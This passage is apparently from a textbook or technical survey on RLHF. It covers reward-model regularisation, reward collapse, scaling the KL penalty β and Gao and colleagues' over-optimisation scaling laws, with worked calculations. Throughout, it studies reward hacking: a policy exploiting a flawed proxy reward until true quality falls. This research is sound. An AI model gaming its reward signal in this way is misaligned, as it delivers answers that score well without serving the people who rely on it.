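for each score r. The penalty is smallest at zero and grows without limit as a score approaches either end. With a fixed range, developers can replace the reward model without having to retune the PPO settings that depend on the size of the reward.

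With λ = 0.02 on both scores, a pair on which labellers split 75 to 25 keeps its calibrated gap of 1.1 almost exactly. A pair whose labels all agree settles at a gap of about 5.2, whereas the ordinary loss would keep widening it without limit. λ and the width of the range determine the 5.2, so a dangerous mistake would produce the same gap as a clumsy opening sentence if every labeller had rejected both.

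The barrier also limits scores only for answers in the training data. Unless the network's output layer is bounded, an unusual answer from the policy can still score 9.

### Sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the source of large scores inside the network. A reward model represents a prompt and answer as a long vector h, its last hidden state, and multiplies this by a weight vector W:

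r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(angle between W and h).

They found that the length of W stayed close to 1, its starting value, throughout training. The hidden states of chosen and rejected answers, however, moved further and further apart. They argue that training makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much, and that this is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar answers. (They call this failure over-optimisation, though it concerns the reward model's own accuracy before anyone trains a policy with it.)

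The same algebra shows that a pair with very different hidden states produces a larger update to W than a pair with similar ones. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) proposes a normalised loss, NormBT, to help reward models learn from pairs with subtle differences.

The remedy from Hong and colleagues is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · (mean of all the scores in the batch)².

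It isn't clear from this formula why the gaps should shrink, since scores of 10 and −10 average to zero. Over random batches, the expected penalty is the square of the overall mean score, plus the variance of the pairs' midpoints divided by the number of pairs in a batch. This discourages differences in average score between prompts but doesn't limit the gap between the two scores in a pair. However, the gradient printed in the paper is for a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which would shrink every large score. The explanation in terms of outliers fits this second penalty much better.

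Whatever the mechanism, the method did well in their tests. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They then tested them on familiar and new prompts, with answers from familiar and new language models, and the regularised models agreed best with ArmoRM in all four settings. New language models were a harder test than new prompts. With the ordinary loss, Kendall's τ, a measure of ranking agreement, fell from 0.705 on new prompts to 0.587 when the answers also came from new language models. A loss that pushed the scores further apart did worse than the ordinary loss, which supports the argument about growth. Dividing out the size of the scores altogether also did worse, so the size seems to carry some useful information.

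An 8-billion-parameter version had more mixed results on RM-Bench, a public test that separates easy pairs from hard ones, where the differences are subtle. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

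The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones, and did not raise overall accuracy. It may still be worthwhile, because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs is the best predictor of the trained policy's quality, while accuracy on easy pairs barely predicts it.

Hong and colleagues also trained policies with RLOO. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of the run when the policy was trained with the ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the regularised one. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, switching from the ordinary model to the regularised one shortened the average answer on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 2,180 to 1,337 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 8.41% to 9.02%. The paper's abstract reports the relative change in win rate, a "7% increase", but the absolute change is 0.61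 percentage points, which is small for a test with 805 prompts. The reduction in length is much more convincing. However, the ordinary reward model in the 8-billion-parameter comparison was another team's published checkpoint, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two models.

### Reward collapse

If the labels contain no disagreement and the network can fit all of them, the data determine only the order of the scores, and the spacing depends on the loss and on whatever limits the scores. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) show in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that the spacing can then be the same for every prompt.

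They consider n answers per prompt, ranked from best to worst, with scores r₁ to rₙ between 0 and 1. Training maximises

sum over prompts of Σ U(rᵢ − rⱼ), taken over all pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j.

U is an increasing function called the utility. With U(z) = log sigmoid(z), the sum is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. The sum depends on the prompt only through the scores, so the same n scores maximise it for every prompt.

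Their theorem assumes that U is strictly increasing and strongly concave, meaning that its slope falls at a rate of at least μ. The best set of scores is then unique, up to a constant added to all of them. If a reward model's total is within μnε²/2 of the maximum, every training answer's score is within ε of the best score for its rank, apart from an offset c(x) for the prompt. A reward model that fits its rankings closely enough must therefore use nearly the same gaps between scores for every training prompt.

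With three answers the calculation is short. Raising the top score improves two terms of the sum and worsens none, so r₁ = 1. For the same reason r₃ = 0. If the middle score is m, what remains is

U(1 − m) + U(m) + U(1).

The slope with respect to m, the middle answer's score, is U′(m) − U′(1 − m). Because U is strictly concave, the slope is zero only at m = 0.5. The three answers therefore score 1, 0.5 and 0, even if the middle answer is almost as good as the best one. With log sigmoid as U, scoring the middle answer 0.9 instead of 0.5 would raise the loss for the prompt by 0.037. With four answers, log sigmoid gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the two best answers tie although the labeller ranked one above the other.

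For large n, Song and colleagues derive the full distribution of scores, which in several cases is a symmetric Beta distribution. Beta(a, a) is uniform between 0 and 1 when a = 1, and for smaller a it is concentrated near 0 and 1.

| Utility U(z) | Scores of many ranked answers |
|---|---|
| z^γ, with 0 < γ < 1 | Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2), strongly piled up at the ends |
| log z | Beta(½, ½), less piled up |
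| −z^(−γ), with 0 < γ ≤ 1 | Beta((1 + γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2), uniform when γ = 1 |
| log sigmoid(z) | at least 35% exactly 0 and at least 35% exactly 1 |

(The case −1/z is an old physics problem, about where equal electric charges come to rest when they repel each other along a line.)

### What a policy would learn from collapsed scores

Right answers to a factual question such as "What is the capital of New Zealand?" should score high, and wrong ones low. Answers to a request for a short story should usually get a range of scores. After collapse, three answers to either kind of prompt score 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the RLOO advantages for three answers to each kind of prompt, with made-up values for the scores the answers deserve.

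| Answers | Deserved scores | Advantages they would give | Advantages after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, one wrong | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 |
| One right, two wrong | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 |
| Three good stories | 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 | 0.075, 0, −0.075 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 |

In the first row, the policy learns nothing from the second right answer. It also learns to prefer one right answer over another as strongly as a right answer over a wrong one, so it may pick up a style of wording along with the fact. In the second row, the better of the two wrong answers gets no penalty. With the stories, a slight preference produces an update ten times too large, and the policy could move quickly towards one kind of story and lose variety. GRPO would remove this difference in scale anyway, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22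 for both sets of story scores.

Song and colleagues did not train a policy, so their collapse experiments did not test for this damage. They suspect collapse is partly responsible for GPT-4's poor calibration after RLHF, but leave the effect on language models to future work. The theorem also covers only ranked answers, so the scores of a policy's new answers depend on how the reward model generalises.

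### Choosing the utility by prompt

Song and colleagues propose using a different utility for each kind of prompt. For questions with a definite answer, they use U(z) = z, which pushes the scores to 0 and 1. For open-ended requests, they use U(z) = −1/z, which spreads the scores evenly. They suggest log sigmoid for prompts that mix the two. Annotators or a language model would decide how open-ended each prompt is.

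This makes the shape of the scores depend on the type of prompt, but within each type the scores still depend only on rank. With U(z) = z and four answers, the sum is 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄. It is largest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, whether one of the answers is correct or three are. If only one is correct, a wrong answer also scores 1. A ranking does not show which answers are correct, so someone has to check them to put the boundary between high and low scores in the right place.

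In the first of two experiments, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 128 StackExchange questions with five ranked answers each. Over ten epochs, the scores for different questions converged on the same pattern.

The second tested the remedy on artificial data, where an answer's true reward was its length in words. It cut answers to eight lengths per question, spread between 10 and 80 words for "open-ended" questions and clustered around 30 and 60 for "closed-ended" ones. A phrase in each prompt identified its type. After training on 8,192 questions, a reward model with any single utility gave both types the same distribution of scores, while the prompt-aware version gave them different distributions. The pattern also held on 16 test questions. The experiment confirms that the utility controls the distribution of scores when the type of every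 prompt is known and no ranking is wrong.

### Where the result applies

Most reward models don't bound their scores. With log sigmoid, the best-fitting scores are then infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply as it stands, but a weaker form of the problem remains. If three scores start equal and can move freely, the top one rises at the same rate as the bottom one falls, and the middle one stays halfway between them. The gaps keep growing, but after a given number of steps they are the same on every prompt. A penalty on the size of the scores would stop the growth but leave the spacing equal.

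The theorem also assumes that the model almost fits its training data. A model trained for ten epochs on 128 prompts can easily do this, but one trained for a single epoch on 4 million comparisons, as at Cohere, is much less likely to. Song and colleagues accept that early stopping can avoid collapse, but object that the stopping point is somewhat arbitrary and that the model may not learn other features it needs.

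Repeated labels remove the cause more directly. If several people compare each pair, and a share pᵢⱼ of them prefer answer i to answer j, the sum for a prompt becomes

Σ [ pᵢⱼ · U(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) · U(rⱼ − rᵢ) ].

The win rates now add information about the prompt to the objective. Suppose people prefer the best answer to the second 55% of the time, and the second to the third 95% of the time. With log sigmoid and no bound, the calibrated gaps between their scores are 0.20 and 2.94. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 1, 0.94 and 0, so the second answer scores almost as high as the best.

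Noise in the rankings helps much less when each set of answers is ranked only once. Song and colleagues point out that real rankings are often noisy, but a network that memorises one noisy ranking per prompt will still space the scores evenly, with some answers in the wrong order. Disagreement can limit the gap between two scores only if conflicting labels affect the same score, either because several people compared the same two answers or because the network treats similar answers alike.

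## Setting the KL penalty to match the reward scale

Two reward models can rank all answers in the same order and still give scores on very different scales. Policy training subtracts a KL penalty, multiplied by a coefficient β, from these scores, so the same β can keep the policy close to the reference with one reward model and barely restrain it with another.

### The best policy under the penalty

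For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is the best policy, solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel and leave

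β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Lambert gives essentially this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature, and control theorists derived versions of it in 2005 and 2007 (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026).

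Nobody computes π* for a real language model, because that would mean listing every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes PPO as one way to approximate π* by sampling.

Comparing two answers removes Z:

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β.

Training adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the reference policy's log-odds. If the rewards are calibrated and 75% of people prefer a to b, the gap is log 3, so with β = 1 the best policy triples the odds of a over b. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, as if there were ten independent and equally strong pieces of evidence for a.

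Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the best policy under the KL penalty can still favour the answer people like less, if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. Suppose the reference policy writes the worse answer 20 times as often as the better one, and the better one scores 2 points higher. With β = 1, the odds shift towards the better answer by a factor of 7.4, which still leaves the worse answer 2.7 times as likely. Lowering β to 0.5 increases the shift to a factor of 55 and makes the better answer 2.7 times as likely.

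### Multiplying the rewards is the same as dividing β

If someone multiplies every reward by a positive number c, the objective becomes

E[c · r] − β · KL = c · ( E[r] − (β/c) · KL ).

Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by c, because the two resulting objectives differ only by the factor c.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them at 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the weights π_ref · e^r are 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.86, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results when the scores are halved or tripled, with β still at 1.

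| Scores | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 |
| 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.05 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.27 |
| 0, 3, 9 | 0.7% | 9% | 91% | 3.9 |

The ranking and the reward model's pair accuracy are the same in every row. But if the reward model has overrated the third answer, the mistake affects 11% of replies with the original scores and 91% with the tripled scores.

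β is measured in points of reward per nat. The meaning of a point varies between reward models, so a β of 0.05 from somebody else's recipe means little without the reward scale it was used with. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of KL penalties in long training runs, treats any β up to 0.1 as standard practice and 1.0 as excessive, using it only as a stress test. This makes sense if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, because β = 1 then lets training multiply the odds of a right answer by at most 2.7. With a reward model whose scores range over 20 points, β = 1 may be too weak.

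The equivalence also applies when a developer corrects an overconfident reward model with a temperature. Dividing the rewards by T = 2 weakens them relative to the KL penalty, so β must also be halved to keep the same optimum. Leaving β unchanged doubles the effective strength of the penalty. The developer may want this, but should choose it deliberately.

The common practice of periodically resetting the reference policy to the current policy changes the effective β, even if the stated β stays the same. Each round weights the answers by another factor of e^(r/β), and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the example, three full rounds at β = 1 would bring the third answer's probability to 91%. In the paper's experiments, the proxy reward matched the predicted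 equivalence, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with the equivalent smaller β. The path that training takes towards the optimum evidently matters too.

In other cases the reward's scale can't be looked up. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a student model using the log-ratio between a teacher's probabilities after and before the teacher's own reinforcement learning. By the formula for π*, that log-ratio is r/β − log Z, where r is the reward and β the KL coefficient used to train the teacher. Its size therefore depends on β, which can't be determined from the teacher's two sets of weights. The paper concludes that no single KL coefficient for training the student can be calibrated in advance for all teachers and students, and adjusts the coefficient during training.

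### How far the policy drifts

The distance the best policy moves depends on the variance of the rewards. Write t for 1/β and imagine raising t gradually from zero, where the best policy is the reference policy itself. At each point,

rate of change of the average reward = Var(r)

rate of change of the KL divergence = t · Var(r),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the current policy's answers to the prompt. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the second line by differentiating log Z twice. Over a short distance the variance stays close to its value under the reference policy, and adding up the changes from t = 0 to t = 1/β gives

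gain in proxy reward ≈ Var(r) / β

KL ≈ Var(r) / (2β²).

With β fixed, doubling the rewards quadruples their variance, and therefore the KL divergence. At the optimum, β measures how much reward the policy would gain per extra nat of KL divergence if it drifted slightly further from the reference model.

Both formulas are exact if the rewards have a normal distribution, because weighting by e^(r/β) then shifts the distribution up by Var(r)/β without changing its width. Combining them gives a gain of s · √(2 · KL), where s is the standard deviation, so quadrupling the KL only doubles the gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a square-root upper limit of this kind for reward distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the limit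 with an equation, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences from the reference to the policy and from the policy to the reference. In the three-answer example with β = 1, these are 0.27 and 0.20, and the average reward rises by their sum, from 0.42 to 0.89.

The short-distance formula underestimates the KL in this example. The variance of the scores under the reference policy is 0.30, so the formula predicts a KL of 0.15 nats, but the actual KL is 0.27. With tripled scores, it predicts 1.4 nats instead of 3.9. The formula uses only the starting variance, which grows as the rare third answer becomes more common. The error is much larger for reward distributions with a few very high scores, which a later section covers.

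For a given β, the policy drifts furthest on prompts with a wide spread of scores. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. With β = 1, the formula gives 0.125 nats for the first half and 2 nats for the second. A monitoring chart would show the average, about 1.06 nats, although 94% of the drift comes from the second half.

With a single β, the policy moves further from the reference model on prompts where the reward model's scores are more spread out. If the reward model is calibrated, a wide spread means that people agree strongly about which answers are better, so the policy has good reason to move further. If the reward model is overconfident on some kinds of prompt, the policy moves further on those prompts than people's preferences justify, and a single β can't correct this because it applies to every prompt.

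As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer that the reference policy could produce. The KL divergence approaches −log π_ref(y) for that answer, which is 4.6 nats for the third answer in the example. For a language model, this limit can be hundreds of nats because any particular long answer has a very small probability under the reference policy.

Real policies may collapse earlier, because a network can't represent every distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the choice between policies that the network can represent. For example, one policy might write varied answers, 98% of them correct, at a distance of 1 nat from the reference, while another always writes the same correct answer, at 10 nats. With β = 0.01, the penalised objective is 0.97 for the varied policy and 0.90 for the repetitive one.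 With β = 0.001, the values are 0.979 and 0.990, so the repetitive policy scores higher. If β is small enough, even a tiny advantage in reward outweighs any loss of variety.

### Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation

GRPO divides the rewards for a prompt by their standard deviation s and, in the standard form set out in *expo* (2026), keeps the penalty outside this division. If s is treated as a constant, the objective for that prompt is

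E[r/s] − β · KL = (1/s) · ( E[r] − βs · KL ).

Measured in the reward model's original points, the KL coefficient is now βs. Tripling every score also triples βs, so a developer can switch to a reward model with larger scores without weakening the penalty relative to the reward.

Replacing β with βs in the drift formula gives a KL of about s² / (2β²s²), or 1/(2β²), for every prompt. Standardisation therefore makes the policy drift about as far on a prompt whose answers differ only slightly in wording as on one whose answers differ in whether they are true. It also amplifies noise when the scores barely differ, as discussed in a separate section below.

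However, s isn't really a constant. GRPO computes it from the current policy's answers, and it shrinks once the policy settles on one answer, so βs shrinks as well and the penalty weakens just as the policy is collapsing. The three-answer example shows how much this can matter. With standardised rewards and β = 1, reward and penalty balance when the third answer reaches about 13%. If β is below about 0.43, there is no mix of the three answers at which they balance, and the policy keeps moving until it almost always gives the third. Without standardisation, β = 0.4 would stop it at 77%. (The calculation assumes an exact standard deviation. In practice the policy stops slightly short, because implementations add a small constant to s and because a group of identical answers produces no reward signal at all.)

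The alternative is to put the penalty inside the reward. Each answer's reward becomes r − β · log(π/π_ref), which the algorithm then standardises. Dividing by the standard deviation scales the score and the penalty by the same factor, so their balance stays the same. The coefficient β is therefore still measured in the reward model's original points, and tripling the scores makes the penalty a third as strong relative to them.

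The four answers from the table of RLOO and GRPO advantages illustrate the difference. Suppose β = 1 and the policy already makes C and D more probable than the reference does, with log-ratios of 1 and 4 respectively.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| log(π/π_ref) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Advantage, penalty outside | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Same, scores tripled | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |
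| Advantage, penalty inside | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Same, scores tripled | −1.18 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 1.55 |

When the KL penalty is a separate term outside the reward, it still pulls D back towards the reference with the same strength whether or not the scores are tripled. If the penalty is inside the reward, D does no better than B with the original scores, but the tripled scores push D up almost as strongly as they would with no penalty.

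Putting the penalty inside the reward has another drawback. At the optimum, r − β · log(π*/π_ref) equals β · log Z for every answer, so the standard deviation is zero. Near the optimum, the algorithm divides by a very small number and mostly magnifies noise. *ARES* (2025) also argues for a separate penalty, because merging it into the reward makes the advantages more variable. That is true if the penalty has little to do with the score. In the table, however, the highest-scoring answers also drifted furthest, so the penalty reduces the variance of the rewards.

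Lambert notes that PPO implementations traditionally include the KL penalty in the reward. A PPO team and a GRPO team that both report "β = 0.04" may therefore be using quite different penalties, even with the same reward model.

### Which methods respond to the scale

The next table compares tripling every reward with tripling the rewards on only some prompts, as might happen if a reward model is overconfident about one topic.

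| Method | All rewards tripled | Tripled on some prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect |
| Optimum of the penalised objective | Same as β/3 | Same as β/3 on those prompts |
| PPO or RLOO with Adam, no penalty | Almost no effect | Those prompts have more influence on each update |
| PPO or RLOO with Adam and a penalty | Same as β/3 | Weaker penalty and more influence for those prompts |
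| Rewards divided by one standard deviation for the whole batch, penalty outside | No effect | Weaker penalty on those prompts, stronger on the rest |
| GRPO, penalty outside | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO, penalty inside before dividing | Same as β/3 | Same as β/3 on those prompts |

Even when GRPO keeps the KL penalty outside the reward, it cancels a constant multiplier on the scores but not a change in their relative spacing, which still alters the advantages. Only best-of-n depends solely on the order of the scores.

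The third row is the case that Gao and colleagues relied on when they rescaled their proxy rewards only after training. Adam changes each weight by

step size · m / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v is a running average of its square. Tripling every reward triples both m and √v, so the step stays the same. The averages take time to adjust, though, so a sudden change of scale in the middle of a run would still cause some unusually large or small steps. PPO's value network would also have to learn larger numbers. With a KL penalty, tripling the reward triples only one part of the gradient, and the update points in a different direction.

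Dividing rewards by their standard deviation for each prompt affects training even without a KL penalty. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses this division as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary less. Adam can't adjust the step for each prompt because it uses only the gradient for the whole batch.

### Choosing β

The effect of β depends on the reward scale, so it makes more sense to choose a target KL divergence from the reference policy and then find the β that produces it. The target is in nats, which mean the same thing for every reward model.

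1. Sample several answers per prompt from the reference policy and score them. Compute the variance of the scores for each prompt separately, then average over prompts. The variance over the whole pool would include differences between prompts, which don't affect the optimum.
2. Choose a KL target K. The next section discusses how large it can be before true quality falls.
3. Solve the drift formula for a starting value, β = √(average variance / 2K). With an average variance of 2.25 and a target of 10 nats, this gives about 0.34. The calculation is for rewards that the algorithm doesn't standardise.
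4. Train with several values around this one, each about three times the last, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Record the KL divergence reached in each run, and have people or an independent judge compare the answers.
5. Repeat the procedure whenever the reward model changes. If the new scores are simply larger or smaller, multiplying β by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one gives the same optimum.

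The starting value of β from the formula applies to a policy trained until it stops changing, but many runs end long before that. In these runs, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the policy's drift as much as β does, so the best β in a sweep can be far below the starting value.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) published a sweep of this kind in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts using Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by its standard deviation. Each proxy reward model started from the same base model as its policy, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. They tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and kept the one with the highest win rate against human-written summaries, as judged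 by the gold reward model.

| Policy | Chosen β | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.01 | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 27.3% | 66.9% |

The best β differed by a factor of ten between the Pythia and Qwen models, even though the task and the gold reward model were the same. The two proxy reward models may have had different scales. But the policies also differed, and the Pythia model trained for 2,000 steps while the Qwen model trained for 500, so the sweep doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a β tuned for one model can be badly wrong for another. Ono and colleagues also retuned β when they changed the amount of preference data used to train the reward model.

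The Pythia result shows why a sweep should record quality throughout each run. The policy's win rate reached 55.8% during training, then fell to 21.0% by the end. With β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats, a very large drift for summaries of at most 53 tokens. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the drift formula would put the optimum for this β at 5,000 nats. The formula is unreliable at KLs that large, but the penalty was clearly too weak to stop the policy near its best point. The next section covers whether a stronger penalty does any better than stopping early.

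Ono and colleagues could use the gold reward to choose β because their experiment was artificial. A developer who has only a proxy reward model should not choose β by proxy reward, because that would nearly always select the weakest penalty.

Mukobi and colleagues tested KL coefficients from 0 to 0.5, with five random seeds, for SuperHF, a method that samples a batch of answers, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains the policy to imitate it. With no penalty, the policy earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers to different questions. With a coefficient of 0.35, it lost a little reward and kept almost all of its original variety. A wider range of coefficients worked when training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. These results don't show what coefficient to use for PPO, because SuperHF uses the reward only to pick the best answer. It weighs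 the penalty against the imitation loss, so multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant would not affect training.

Their PPO baseline needed months of tuning and hundreds of runs, and in one set of sweeps 37% of the PPO runs diverged. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation and centring them improved performance, while shifting the average reward to zero made no noticeable difference. This fits the theory, in which a constant added to the rewards cancels out but a constant multiplying them does not.

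### Adjusting β during training

Instead of sweeping, a developer can let a controller find β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this as common practice and credits the idea to OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences. The simplest version raises β when the policy has drifted past the target and lowers it otherwise. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a language model to design power converters, uses

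new β = old β · e^(α · (KL − target)),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1, a target of 10 nats and a current KL of 12, each update raises β by 22%. If the rewards triple, the controller should settle at three times the old β and the policy should end up in the same place.

*Pixelis* (2026), a system for reasoning about images, adds two terms, one for how long the error has lasted and one for how fast it is changing. These help β settle sooner and overshoot less. The system also averages the measured KL over recent steps and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. The lower limit is useful because a policy that has trouble raising its reward may keep its KL below the target for a long time. Without the limit, the controller would keep lowering β, and almost no penalty would remain when the policy finally found something to exploit.

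The KL target in *Pixelis* is 0.15 nats per token, whereas the formulas in this section give the KL for a whole answer. For a 200-token answer, this target comes to 30 nats, and the total grows if training makes the answers longer. A developer who mixes up the two units can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

The measurement itself is noisy. The usual estimate samples answers from the policy and averages log(π/π_ref), which is negative for any answer that has become less probable. The first answer in the three-answer example, which fell from 60% to 32%, contributes −0.62. Many GRPO implementations use a different estimate, which *expo* writes as

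π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1.

The extra terms average to zero over the policy's samples, so the estimate has the same mean but is never negative. For the first answer, it is 0.24.

A controller keeps the average KL divergence near its target, but the divergence can still vary widely between prompts. If the reward model is overconfident about medical questions, the policy will still drift further on those prompts than on others, and the average of 10 nats will hide the difference. Logging the KL divergence separately for each kind of prompt would show the problem, and fitting a separate temperature for each kind, as in the calibration test, would reduce it.

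## How far a policy can be optimised before true quality falls

The method for choosing β starts from a KL target. A good target is close to the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks. Researchers have located that peak mainly in synthetic experiments, where a large reward model supplies the gold reward.

### The experiment behind the scaling laws

Gao and colleagues copied OpenAI's setup for InstructGPT but replaced the human labellers with their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained the proxy reward models on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. They optimised it against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n.

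One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

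Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The average gain in gold reward, R, followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. This β is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in nearly all of these runs.

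If training changes the policy by a small amount δ, the average reward usually changes in proportion to δ. The KL divergence changes in proportion to δ², because it is at its minimum, zero, when the policy equals the reference, so the reward at first grows in proportion to √KL. Anthropic had already found a nearly straight line between reward and √KL in its own RLHF runs in 2022, and gave this explanation. The same square root appears in the gain of s · √(2 · KL) for normally distributed rewards. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, the terms with β bend the gold reward away from the straight line. The proxy reward kept growing roughly in proportion to √KL, although they found no formula that fitted it well.

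Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

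For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β · log d. It reaches zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

where the gain is β · d. The gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), or about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Suppose a fit for reinforcement learning gives α = 1 and β = 0.4. The peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.8 points above its starting value. By 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. If β were 0.36 instead, the peak would be at 35 nats. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a 10% error in one constant can move the estimated peak by 75%. A stopping point estimated by fitting the formula to the early part of a run is therefore not very reliable.

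True quality changes fairly little near its peak. If x is d divided by the value of d at the peak, the gain as a share of its maximum is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

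Stopping at half the ideal KL loses less true quality than going to double it, so it makes sense to choose a target somewhat below the best estimate of the ideal.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no training run in which to measure the KL divergence, but there is a formula for it. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, all n − 1 other samples must score below it, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

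KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL, in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

For large n, best-of-n sampling needs about 2.7 times as many samples for each extra nat of KL divergence. The compute required is alone enough to keep most uses below about 6 nats.

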